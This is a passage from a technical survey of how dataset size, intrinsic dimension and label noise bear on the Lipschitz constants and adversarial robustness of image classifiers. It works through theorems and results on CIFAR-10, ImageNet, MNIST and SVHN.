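Each hundredfold increase in data multiplies the slope by about 1.6 for the partial fit and 2.5 for the exact fit. The rate n^(1/d) is therefore right for random, evenly distributed inputs when the function only has to fit below the noise level. The guaranteed values are thousands of times too small because the proof uses loose constants. The theorem is therefore useful for estimating how L grows with more data, but not how large it is for a particular dataset.

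### Inputs on a thin surface or a few points

Wu and colleagues state that their well-spaced dataset exists for any distribution on the unit ball, but this is not true in general. Their proof picks points from the whole ball, including places where a given distribution may never produce an input.

Suppose all inputs lie on a straight line of length 2 through a three-dimensional ball. According to the claim, 1,000 possible inputs should all be at least 0.1 apart, and a function with a slope of at most 20 should fit any labels on them. But among any 1,000 points on this line, two are at most 2/999 (about 0.002) apart. If those two have labels of −1 and 1, any function that fits them must have a slope of at least 999 somewhere between them.

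In three dimensions, the slope needed to fit opposite labels on neighbouring points depends on whether the data fill a solid region, a surface or a curve. For n evenly spread points, *Nice point sets can have nasty Delaunay triangulations* gives the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between points as order n^(1/3) for a solid region, n^(1/2) for a surface of bounded curvature and n for a curve of bounded curvature. Since the overall size of the data is fixed, the slope grows at the same rates.

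The lower bound n^(1/d) still holds for thin data, but it is too weak. If the inputs lie in a flat k-dimensional slice of the space, with k at least 3, the theorem also applies within the slice, where it gives the stronger bound n^(1/k). For a million examples in a 3-dimensional slice of a 100-dimensional space, n^(1/k) is 100, while n^(1/d) is only about 1.15.

A distribution on a few points fails in a different way. If there are only ten possible inputs, a dataset of 1,000 examples contains each of them about 100 times, often with conflicting labels. A function can output only one value for each input, so it cannot match conflicting labels. The best fit outputs the average of the labels for each input, and its expected squared error on an input that occurs m times is σ²(1 − 1/m). With m = 100, this is only about 1% below the noise level.

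As n grows, m grows too, and for any fixed ε, eventually no function can fit the data to ε below the noise level. The dimension bound is still correct, but no function meets its condition. More data averages the noise away without making the function steeper, because the distances between the ten points never change. The curse requires new examples to keep falling close to old ones without coinciding with them.

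### The "blessing of dimensionality"

The dimension bound falls as d rises, and Wu and colleagues call this the "blessing of dimensionality". The same number of points can be further apart in a space with more dimensions.

Under the maximum norm, for example, the ball of radius 1 is a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. In d dimensions it has 2^d corners, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions and more than a billion in thirty. Any two corners are a distance of 2 apart, so a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit any labels of −1 and 1 on all of them.

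Whether a dataset is too large therefore depends on how n compares with d. If n = d³, then n^(1/d) is about 2 in ten dimensions and about 1.02 in a thousand. More generally, the bound stays close to 1 when n is a fixed power of a large d. If n is c^d for a constant c, the bound is of order c, and it grows without limit only when n grows faster than every such exponential. For this reason, Wu and colleagues call their results a "two-fold law". When n is a power of d, they expect more parameters to help, and when n grows faster than exponentially in d, no smooth fit exists.

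Wu and colleagues acknowledge that extra dimensions also help the attacker, who can change more pixels. Moreover, a lower bound that falls as d grows doesn't guarantee that a smoother function can fit the data. An added coordinate allows a smoother fit only if it separates inputs that were close together. For example, adding a coordinate that has the same value for every input lowers n^(1/d) but leaves all distances unchanged, so the smallest possible Lipschitz constant stays the same.

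### Distributions that require exponentially many examples

Wu and colleagues also proved a companion theorem about having too little data. It covers any learning algorithm that always returns a function with Lipschitz constant at most L, whether or not the function fits the noise. Let the noise level be at most 1/2, and choose a number a between 0 and 1/2. Then there is a distribution for which

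n < ½ · (2L/(1 − 2a))^d

implies an expected population error of at least σ² + min(1/4, a). With L = 1 and a = 1/4, the threshold is half of 4^d, which is 524,288 examples in ten dimensions.

The proof considers two kinds of distribution, and only one of them involves the amount of data. In the other, two inputs are very close together and usually have opposite labels. A function with a small Lipschitz constant has to give them similar outputs, so it has a large error on at least one of them, however much data there is. Since the theorem requires only that the learner do badly on some distribution, this case satisfies it at every n, whether or not the condition on n holds.

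The other case has many separated inputs whose labels follow no pattern, such as the corners of the cube with labels chosen at random. If a coin toss fixes each corner's usual label and 10% of the recorded labels are wrong, the noise level is 0.36 and the ideal output at each corner is 0.8 or −0.8. A function with a Lipschitz constant of 0.8 can produce the ideal output at every corner, so the lack of a pattern does not prevent the function from being smooth.

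A 20-dimensional cube has 1,048,576 corners, so 100,000 examples leave more than 90% of them unseen. At an unseen corner, the learner has no information, and its expected squared error exceeds the noise level by at least 0.64, whatever method it uses. With 100 million examples, each corner appears about 95 times. Averaging the labels at each corner then gives nearly the right output with a slope of at most 1.

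This confirms that some distributions require a number of examples exponential in d. They do so because the label of one corner gives no information about the label of any other, not because the functions are restricted to smooth ones. Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem needs only about √d examples for robustness, because every example helps to estimate the same direction.

Wu and colleagues point out that the two theorems match. A smooth function can memorise noise only up to a number of examples exponential in d, while accurate learning may require at least that many. There may therefore be no dataset size at which a learner that memorises noise produces a function that is both smooth and accurate. Averaging on the corners avoids this conflict because it becomes more accurate with more data without having to fit individual labels.

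### Errors measured under attack

The dimension bound concerns squared error on unaltered inputs. More and colleagues asked whether the rate changes when error is measured as the largest squared error an attacker can cause by altering the input within a budget ρ.

They first compared the complexity of the attacked errors with that of ordinary errors. For a function f, let f⁺(x) be its highest value within ρ of x, and f⁻(x) its lowest. If f has Lipschitz constant L, so do f⁺ and f⁻. The worst error at x is the error of either f⁺ or f⁻, because the squared error is largest at one end of the range of possible outputs. The Rademacher complexity of the attacked errors is therefore at most twice the bound for ordinary errors, and is still of order L/n^(1/d).

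If a learner keeps L fixed, the difference between its error under attack on training data and on new data shrinks to zero as examples accumulate, because that difference is at most of order L/n^(1/d), plus a small term for chance. More and colleagues used the bound to find how large L must be, and concluded that functions which fit below the noise level need a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d) in this setting too.

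They then repeated the analysis at what they call the local scale, for functions whose squared attacked error has an average of at most r. Here they found a different dependence. Up to constants that depend on d, and leaving out the term for chance, a function that fits below the noise level satisfies

L ≥ Δ / ( ρ√(σ² − ε) + D·n^(−1/d) + ρ√Δ ), where Δ = ε − n^(−1/d) − √(r/n),

provided that Δ is positive. D is the diameter of the input space.

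When the budget ρ is zero, the bound becomes Δn^(1/d)/D, which grows at the familiar rate. When ρ is positive, the terms containing it remain as n grows, so the bound levels off at a value proportional to 1/ρ. The more exact inequality behind the bound levels off at (σ − √(σ² − ε))/ρ, which is 10 for coin-toss labels, exact interpolation and a budget of 0.1. The term √(r/n) has little effect, because r is at most 16 and n^(−1/d) shrinks much more slowly. With a million examples in ten dimensions, n^(−1/d) is about 0.25 and √(r/n) is at most 0.004.

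The calculation for the full class drops the terms with ρ, which is probably why perturbations become visible only at the local scale. This is a simpler explanation than the one More and colleagues suggest, which is that the full class contains so many functions. Their lower bound for the gap between training and population error under attack, σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)², is the same for the full class and the smaller one, and it falls as L rises. If the full-class calculation keeps the terms with ρ, its bound levels off as it does for the smaller class.

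The functions themselves keep getting steeper despite the levelling off. They still fit the unaltered training data below the noise level, so Wu and colleagues' theorem applies to them directly, and their Lipschitz constants must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d) for any budget.

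## What the theorem implies for real image datasets

How much the curse of big data matters for a photograph dataset depends mostly on the dimension d. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L contains the factor n^(1/d). If d is the number of pixel values, this factor hardly changes at any size a dataset could reach. If d is the much smaller intrinsic dimension, the factor grows, but slowly.

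### Counting every pixel value

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. The training set has 50,000 images, so the factor n^(1/d) is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.0035. The factor would be exactly 1 for a single image, so using the full training set raises it by 0.35%.

Larger collections tend to have larger images, which lowers the factor further. At 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528, and the factor for 22 billion images is about 1.0002.

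Doubling the factor takes 2^d times as much data, because (2^d · n)^(1/d) = 2 · n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, that is about 10^925 times as many images. Even a 1% increase takes about 19 trillion (1.01^3,072) times as many.

The constants in the proof make the guarantee weaker still. For CIFAR-10 the constant K is about 96.09. Suppose that the labels are coin tosses of −1 and 1 and the function fits them exactly, so that ε has its largest possible value of 1. With a 5% chance of failure, the theorem of Wu and colleagues gives

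L ≥ (1.0035 / 96.09) · (0.125 − 0.0061) ≈ 0.0012.

A simpler argument gives a bound about 800 times higher. The inputs lie in a ball of diameter 2, so two images with labels of −1 and 1 are at most 2 apart. The function has to change by 2 over that distance, so L is at least 1. The theorem would give a higher bound than this only with about 10^8,864 images.

### How noisy real labels are

Real labels are much less random than coin tosses. This limits ε, which cannot exceed the noise level σ² because a training error cannot be negative. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) counts a CIFAR-10 test label as wrong if the most common answer among about 50 people is a different class, which makes 0.8% of the labels wrong. If the training labels have the same error rate and the ten classes are divided into two groups labelled −1 and 1, at most 0.8% of these labels are flipped, so σ² is at most about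 0.032.

Even for an exact fit, ε/8 is then only 0.004, less than the 0.0061 that the theorem subtracts for chance, so the lower bound is negative and rules out nothing. It would become positive at about 117,000 images. With the 3.3% error rate that Wu and colleagues quote, the bound for CIFAR-10 is positive, but only about 0.0001.

ImageNet has many more errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation set of its standard 1,000-class version in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Guo calculates an error rate of 11.1% from the same annotations, after excluding images the annotators were unsure about. Guo's figure from an older relabelling is 15.7%. The two relabellings agree for only 86% of images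 on whether the original label is right. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of about 20%. All these figures are for validation or test images, whereas the theorem concerns training labels.

A dataset's noise level also differs from its error rate, because noise is only the part of the label that the image does not determine. One ImageNet photograph of a sidewinder is labeled as a Saharan horned viper, a snake that looks nearly identical to a non-expert. If every sidewinder had this label, the labels would be wrong but predictable, and a smooth function could fit them. Conversely, a photograph of several objects adds noise even when its label is correct, because the choice among the objects is arbitrary. According to Volkov and colleagues, the search query that retrieved an ImageNet photograph typically determined its label.

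### Using the intrinsic dimension

Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixel values suggests, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension, d, of several datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance t of an image grows like t^d, so an image's tenth-nearest neighbour is only about 7% further away than its fifth-nearest in ten dimensions, and about 2% further in 30. The estimator converts such ratios into a value of d.

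The table gives the range of estimates as the number of neighbours varies from 3 to 20, and the resulting values of n^(1/d). For ImageNet, n is 1.28 million, the number of training images in the 1,000-class version.

| Dataset | n^(1/d) with all pixel values | Estimated intrinsic dimension | n^(1/d) with intrinsic dimension | Growth in data that doubles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.014 | 7–13 | 2.3–4.8 | 128 to 8,192 times |
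| SVHN | 1.004 | 9–19 | 1.8–3.5 | 512 to 524,288 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0035 | 13–26 | 1.5–2.3 | 8,192 to 67 million times |
| ImageNet | 1.0001 | 26–43 | 1.4–1.7 | 67 million to 8.8 trillion times |

At dimension 30, doubling the factor requires 2^30, or about a billion, times as much data. Increasing the dataset 17,000-fold, from 1.28 million images to 22 billion, raises the factor from 1.6 to 2.2.

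A network that fits every label exactly fares worse, because the slope it needs grows like n^(2/d). At dimension 30, that slope doubles with about 33,000 times more data, so going from 1.28 million to 22 billion images would nearly double it.

Using an intrinsic dimension k in the theorem changes its constants as well as its exponent. The proof covers the unit ball with at most (6/r)^d smaller balls of radius r. For data on a k-dimensional surface, that limit would be (A/r)^k, where A depends on the size and shape of the surface. The rest of the proof still holds if 16A replaces the leading 96 in K and 16A√(2 ln 2)/(k − 2) replaces the next term. The proof also assumes that the inputs fill a connected region. If the classes form separate clusters, the count of possible functions must include an extra choice of starting value for each cluster.

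If A stayed at 6, the CIFAR-10 guarantee for coin-toss labels would rise from 0.0012 to 0.0026 if the dimension were 13, or to 0.0018 if it were 26. A more compact dataset would have a smaller A and so a higher guarantee. But with A = 6 and dimension 13, the guarantee would still reach a slope of 1 only with about 10^38 images.

The dimension estimates may be too low. Pope and colleagues tested their estimator on images from BigGAN, a network that generates images from 128 random numbers. They held some of these numbers fixed, so the true dimension could be no higher than the number left free. With 10,000 images, the estimates ranged from 16 to 28 for 32 free numbers and from 20 to 32 for 64, but were no higher for 128. An estimate of about 30 could therefore come from data with a much higher dimension. If ImageNet's dimension were 128, its factor would be only 1.12.

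Three other estimators gave 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR-10, which correspond to factors from 4.7 down to 1.1. Pope and colleagues found all three inaccurate on generated pictures with ten free numbers, so they preferred their own method.

### How quickly neighbours get closer

The dimension that matters for the curse is the one that determines how fast neighbouring images approach each other as n grows. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) measured this rate in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, using random subsets of different sizes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour shrank roughly as n^(−1/15) for MNIST and n^(−1/35) for CIFAR-10.

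At these rates, ten times more data brings neighbours 14% closer on MNIST and 6% closer on CIFAR-10. Halving the distance takes about 33,000 times more data on MNIST and 34 billion times more on CIFAR-10.

The effective dimensions are somewhat higher than most of Pope and colleagues' estimates and are also uncertain. Spigler and colleagues found that, for random points on spheres, distances follow the n^(−1/d) rule only with enough points, and that higher dimensions require more. They matched the image datasets to random points on spheres of dimension 15 and 35, but CIFAR-10 is too small to show whether the match continues at much larger n.

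### How far apart the classes are

Two nearby images force a function to be steep only if their labels differ. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label, using the maximum norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. Their fourth dataset, Restricted ImageNet, sorts images from some ImageNet classes into nine groups.

A classifier can be correct on two images with different labels under every change within the budget only if the images are more than twice the budget apart. The table compares twice the budget with the smallest distances Yang and colleagues found between such images after removing a few faulty ones. For the last column, they replaced all the labels with random ones.

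| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Between training images | Between test and training images | Between training images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the original labels, all four datasets are separated enough for some classifier to be both perfectly accurate and robust on the training images at the usual budget, though SVHN only narrowly. If the CIFAR-10 classes are split into two groups labeled −1 and 1, a slope of 2/0.212, or about 9.4, is enough to fit the labels. A budget of 0.031 allows slopes up to 1/0.031, or about 32.

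The random labels are a more direct test of the curse, because fitting them is pure memorisation. MNIST and CIFAR-10 still have enough separation to pass. A function could memorise random labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and still withstand every change to them within the usual size limit. It would need a slope of about 16, or 8 in the theorem's units, where pixel values run from −1 to 1. That is thousands of times the guaranteed minimum of 0.0012. SVHN and Restricted ImageNet fail because they contain identical or very similar images that received different random labels.

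By a rough extrapolation, CIFAR-10 would fail too at between 4.5 million and 410 million images. The distance between the closest pair with different random labels would have to halve, from 0.125 to about 0.062. If this distance shrinks as n^(−2/d), halving it takes 2^(d/2) times as much data, which is about 90 times at dimension 13 and 8,192 times at dimension 26. Even then, the conflict would affect only the closest pairs, because most images would still be too far from any image with a different label.

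### A robust classifier may exist without being found

These measurements cover only particular images, and with unlimited data, images from different classes might come arbitrarily close. Yang and colleagues argue that such pairs are rare enough not to appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those sets should still be possible. They add that estimates based on optimal transport, which measures how much two distributions can be made to overlap, also showed no unavoidable robust error on standard datasets at typical perturbation sizes.

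To check that ordinary network designs can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained networks robustly with access to the test images. Robust accuracy reached 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. These results do not show that a network could learn the same classifier from the training images alone.

On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of another class is 0.479, compared with 0.476 when labels are assigned at random. So images of the same class are hardly any closer together, in the maximum norm, than images of different classes.

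Without the test images, the networks did much worse. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step attack. TRADES is a training method that penalises changes in the network's output when the input changes within the budget. The local slope is the largest change in the class scores per unit change in the input found by a search within the budget, averaged over test images.

| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Local slope |
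|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 426 |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 98.9% | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

The local slopes are not directly comparable with the slope of 9.4 above, because they add up the changes in all ten class scores and training does not fix the scale of those scores. But the adversarially trained network fits almost all the same labels with a slope one-sixteenth as large as the ordinary network's. Most of the ordinary network's steepness is therefore unnecessary for fitting the data, so crowding cannot explain it.

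The robust methods, however, produce robustness that carries over poorly to new images. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was about 50 percentage points higher on training images than on test images. With TRADES, the gap was 43 points. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the TRADES gap to 26 points and raised robust test accuracy to 52.3%.

### Duplicates with conflicting labels

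The images that Yang and colleagues removed include the clearest cases of labels that rule out a smooth fit. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. Two other SVHN images are nearly identical, and one is clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs each appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other training images are very noisy.

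If two copies of an image have different labels, no function can fit both, and if two nearly identical images do, fitting both can require an extremely steep slope. The smallest Lipschitz constant that fits a real dataset may therefore depend on a handful of such pairs rather than on n^(1/d). A larger dataset is more likely to include these pairs, especially if it gathers copies of the same picture from different websites. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* cites a study that found duplicates in ImageNet's training and validation sets.

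The effect on robust accuracy can still be negligible, because a few pairs may affect very few test images. Yang and colleagues removed only three of SVHN's 73,257 training images to reach a separation of 0.094.

### Cutting the dataset

Wu and colleagues suggest that a dataset too large for its dimension can be remedied by using fewer training examples or by adding coordinates to each input to spread the examples out. They tested neither remedy, and the two works they cite in support are on federated learning and minimax optimisation.

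Removing training images at random barely changes n^(1/d). Discarding half of CIFAR-10 lowers this factor by 0.02% if the dimension d is the number of pixel values, by 2.6% if d is 26, and by 5% if d is 13. Halving the factor when d is 13 would mean keeping six of the 50,000 images.

Randomly removing training examples can help an interpolating classifier when the inputs are dense, as in the earlier example of points on a line with flipped labels. CIFAR-10 is far less dense. The nearest image with a different label is on average about 15 times the usual perturbation budget away, so removing images would eliminate few conflicts within an attacker's reach. A smaller dataset also gives the network less to learn from, and Schmidt and colleagues found that robust accuracy needs more examples than clean accuracy does.

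Removing only the conflicting examples works much better. Deleting three chosen images from SVHN eliminates its worst conflicts, whereas discarding a random half of the dataset leaves both copies of the duplicated image in place a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues took the targeted approach with nearest neighbours, and it improves separation without discarding most of the data.

### Padding the inputs

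Padding images with a constant value leaves every distance between them unchanged, so it does not make a smoother fit possible, even though it lowers n^(1/d). For example, placing each CIFAR-10 image in the middle of a black 224 × 224 square lowers n^(1/d) from 1.0035 to 1.00007.

An experiment by Pope and colleagues is consistent with this, although it measured clean test error rather than robustness. They enlarged generated images by repeating pixels, which adds coordinates but no information. Networks needed about the same number of training images to reach a given test error at every size from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256.

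Random padding separates the training images. Suppose each CIFAR-10 image gets a code of 50 extra coordinates, each set randomly to −1 or 1. The dataset has about 1.25 billion pairs of images, and the chance that at least one pair shares a code is about one in a million. The padded images are therefore almost certainly all at least 2 apart in the maximum norm, so a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit any labels, even conflicting labels on duplicates. Fifty constant coordinates would lower n^(1/d) by the same tiny amount without separating any images, so this factor is a poor guide to whether padding helps.

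But a function can achieve this fit by ignoring the pictures and looking up each label from its code. A new image's code was not in the training set, so the lookup gives no information about its class. A better function would recognise the class from the picture and use the codes only to fit the mislabelled training examples. The memorised noise would then not affect new images. However, both functions fit the training data perfectly, so training error gives no reason to prefer the better one. A learner that leaves the noise unfitted gets the same benefit without codes.

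Informative coordinates, such as a second camera view, are more useful because they can separate images that look alike but belong to different classes. They can also reduce label noise if they explain why the labels differ. But the classifier then depends on these coordinates, so its robustness also depends on how far an attacker can change them.

Adding variation can also make learning harder. Pope and colleagues replaced some of the pixel values in CIFAR-10 images with random noise. With 2,560 dimensions of noise, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose from 13–21 to 136–197. Networks generally needed more training images to reach a given test error as the dimension rose. Part of this increase must be due to the noise overwriting some of the picture.

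## Label noise and adversarial risk in finite datasets, 2021–2023

The curse of big data concerns a function's steepest slope, but adversarial risk measures the harm more directly. At a fixed noise rate, the number of mislabelled examples grows with n until most inputs have one within the perturbation budget, as in the earlier example of flipped labels on a line. Wang and colleagues and Belkin and colleagues had proved versions of this for unlimited data, and two later papers worked out how many examples are needed.

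### A theorem for clustered data

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?*, considered inputs that fall mostly into a limited number of small balls. Suppose that N balls of radius ρ/2, where ρ is the perturbation budget, together contain at least a share c₁ of all inputs, and that each ball contains at least a share c₂/N. Noise flips each training label with probability η. If

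n ≥ (N/(ηc₂)) · log(N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the data has an adversarial risk of at least c₁.

The proof quantifies Belkin and colleagues' covering argument. Each training example has a probability of at least ηc₂/N of landing in a given ball with a wrong label. The chance that a given ball contains no mislabelled example is therefore at most exp(−nηc₂/N), and the condition on n makes this at most δ/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, all N balls contain a mislabelled example. Two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so an attacker can move any input in the ball onto that example. If 1,000 equally likely balls contain all the inputs, and η and δ are both 0.05, about 198,000 examples give at least a 95% chance that the adversarial risk is 100%.

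The theorem makes two strong assumptions, that every ball holds a reasonable share of the data and that all inputs in a ball belong to the same class. If a ball contained both cats and dogs, a cat mislabeled as a dog would endanger only the cats in it, because a dog moved to the same point would still be classified correctly. Paleka and Sanyal doubted that such single-class balls exist for real images. Like Yang and colleagues, they found that CIFAR-10 images of the same class are hardly closer together than images of different classes, so a ball that holds many images probably mixes classes.

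### A guarantee without those assumptions

Paleka and Sanyal removed both assumptions. They required only that the inputs lie in a bounded region, and took N to be its covering number for balls of radius ρ/2. If

n ≥ (8N/η) · log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4.

The proof loses a factor of two in each of two steps. First, it considers only the more common of the two classes, which makes up at least half the inputs, so it no longer matters whether a ball mixes classes. Second, it discards every ball that contains less than 1/(2N) of that class. There are at most N such balls, so together they contain less than half of the class. Each remaining ball very likely contains a mislabelled example, by the same calculation as before. At least a quarter of the inputs are therefore vulnerable.

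For N = 1,000 and η = δ = 0.05, the factor 8N/η is 160,000 and the logarithm is about 10.6, so the theorem requires about 1.7 million examples. About 85,000 of them would be mislabelled, an average of 85 per ball. If the balls were equally likely and each contained a single class, about 5,800 examples would be enough to put a mislabelled point in a quarter of them. The theorem requires many more because it also covers very uneven distributions.

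The same argument works for any part of the data. If a region contains a share μ of the inputs and has covering number N, then (8N/(μη)) log(2N/δ) examples guarantee a risk of at least μ/4. Suppose 20% of inputs fall within a single ball and the rest are spread over a very large space. With the same η and δ, about 3,000 examples guarantee a risk of at least 5%, whatever the number of dimensions. Dense clusters of similar inputs can therefore become vulnerable long before the rest of the data.

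### More examples than any dataset could have

Paleka and Sanyal raised the main objection to their own theorem, which is that it requires an unattainable amount of data. They estimated that it needs more than 10^784 examples for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, when each pixel can be perturbed by up to 0.2. (A ball of radius 0.1 in the maximum norm is a cube with sides of 0.2, so the covering number is actually 5^784, or about 10^548, which is still far too many.) Yet injecting label noise makes networks trained on only 50,000 MNIST images much easier to attack.

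A low intrinsic dimension does not explain the difference. If the covering number grows like (1/ρ)^k, then a given level of risk corresponds to a fixed ηρ^k, where η is the noise rate and ρ is the perturbation budget. Paleka and Sanyal read two points off the CIFAR-10 results of Sanyal and colleagues. One network reached an adversarial error of 80% at a budget of about 0.001 with a noise rate of 0.7, and at about 0.004 with a noise rate of 0.1. A fourfold increase in the budget offset a sevenfold drop in noise, so 4^k = 7 and k is about 1.4. Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 at between 13 and 26. At dimension 13, a 16% larger budget would have been enough. This comparison attributes all the errors to label noise, although networks trained on clean labels are also easy to attack.

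A better proof also cannot remove the problem for all distributions and classifiers. Paleka and Sanyal considered inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, with a correct label that depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. Their classifier is right everywhere except at the mislabelled training points, where it reproduces the wrong labels. With 1.01^d training examples (about 19 trillion when d is 3,072) and any Euclidean perturbation budget below 1/4, its adversarial risk goes to zero as d grows. This is because random points on the sphere are about √2 apart when d is large, so a new input almost never lies within the budget of a training example. The classifier is therefore almost perfectly robust, even though its abrupt jumps at isolated points make it as steep as possible.

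Networks can also memorise labels for real photographs robustly. In *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), a network with a limited Lipschitz constant learned random labels for all 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It reached high accuracy on these labels and high provable robustness around the training images. A dataset of this size therefore does not force a network to be fragile, even when its labels are random.

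### How the learning method amplifies noise

Paleka and Sanyal's explanation is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others. They illustrated it with inputs on a line in a plane. One classifier confines each wrong label to a tiny interval, so only inputs within ρ of a mislabelled point are vulnerable. Another is just as accurate on the line, but each wrong region widens immediately above it, like the bar of a T, so an attacker can reach the bar from any input beneath it. If the bars are wide, about 1/η examples, with only a few wrong labels among them, can make a large share of inputs vulnerable.

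Paleka and Sanyal trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 50 points with three coordinates, after flipping 10% of the labels. The first coordinate determined the correct label, and the third hardly varied. A move of 0.04 along the third coordinate could change the network's prediction almost anywhere, while label noise let moves of the same size within the other two coordinates change it only near mislabelled points.

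Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved a similar effect for linear regression. Suppose each input has a few useful coordinates and a huge number of weak ones, and the weak coordinates form a vector of length 1. The weak vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The shortest weight vector that fits every label stores each example's label noise along that example's weak vector. New inputs barely overlap with any of these vectors, so ordinary predictions stay accurate. But the stored noise adds up to a vector of length about σ√n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and n is the number of examples. An attacker who moves an input a distance ρ along this vector shifts the prediction by about ρσ√n. With σ and ρ both 0.1, the shift is about 0.32 for 1,000 examples and 3.2 for 100,000.

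Hao and Zhang gave conditions under which, as the number of training examples n grows, the ordinary error goes to zero while the error under attack goes to infinity. If the labels have no noise, the fitted weight vector is never longer than the true one and the model stays robust. The harm can occur without crowded inputs, which may help explain why it appears in small datasets. But the theorem requires the number of input coordinates to grow faster than n, so it does not apply to adding more photographs of a fixed size.

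Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal clean and robust error under moderate perturbations. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own result because the noise level in that setting is low.

Paleka and Sanyal conjectured but did not prove that an interpolating neural network with one hidden layer of k neurons has a constant adversarial risk once n reaches 1/η times some polynomial in k and d. The conjecture is informative only for fairly small n, because a network trained on far more examples than it has parameters cannot fit the noisy labels.

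### Injected noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues began with an artificial task based on two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels of one image or the other, flipped some of the labels, and trained a four-layer network. They then attacked it with changes of up to 64 brightness steps out of 255.

When the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, the examples of each digit were so alike that the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and clean and adversarial error both stayed low. At a variance of 0.5, the network fitted every label, clean error rose with the noise rate, and adversarial error rose even more. The result was clearest at a variance of 0.3, where adversarial error climbed rapidly as soon as the network began to memorise wrong labels, while clean error remained very low. In the network's internal representation,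 most successful attacks were close to mislabelled training examples, as the theorem predicts.

Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to a share of the images in the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST and three standard designs (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19) on CIFAR-10. In every case, adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels, while clean error rose much more slowly.

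*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points the other way, reporting that the Lipschitz constant of a network trained on MNIST falls steadily as label noise increases. Its analysis assumes that the noise has no net effect on the direction of training. This assumption fits a network that averages over wrong labels better than one that memorises them, so the result may not conflict with the earlier finding.

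Fitted noise can also reduce accuracy on data from a new source, which is another form of robustness. This accuracy usually rises with accuracy on familiar data, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments where fitted label noise and irrelevant features together break that correlation. The paper questions the common preference for large noisy datasets over smaller clean ones.

### Leaving the noise unfitted

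Networks learn wrong labels late, so stopping training early can prevent some of the harm. After 20 iterations on the two-image task, the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones. Far fewer attacks succeeded at that point than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted all the labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same order in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the noise.

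Adversarial training also discourages memorisation, though perhaps less than Sanyal and colleagues suggested. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. A random label is correct one time in ten, so about 8,100 labels were wrong. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 were mislabelled. Sanyal and colleagues concluded that robust training ignores label noise, but the robust network must have fitted about 7,100 of the wrong labels.

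The contrast was stronger on naturally occurring errors. Sanyal and colleagues identified several mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks reproduced all the wrong labels, while robustly trained networks reproduced none. The robust networks also misclassified unusual images with correct labels, which lowers clean accuracy when similar images appear in the test set. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a Euclidean budget of 1 lowered training accuracy from 99.98% to 86.03% and clean test accuracy from 95.25% to 81.62%.

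Removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* found that robust test accuracy falls late in training even with no injected noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) showed a similar effect in linear classification, where early stopping or a penalty on large weights lowered the robust error.

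### Human labelling errors

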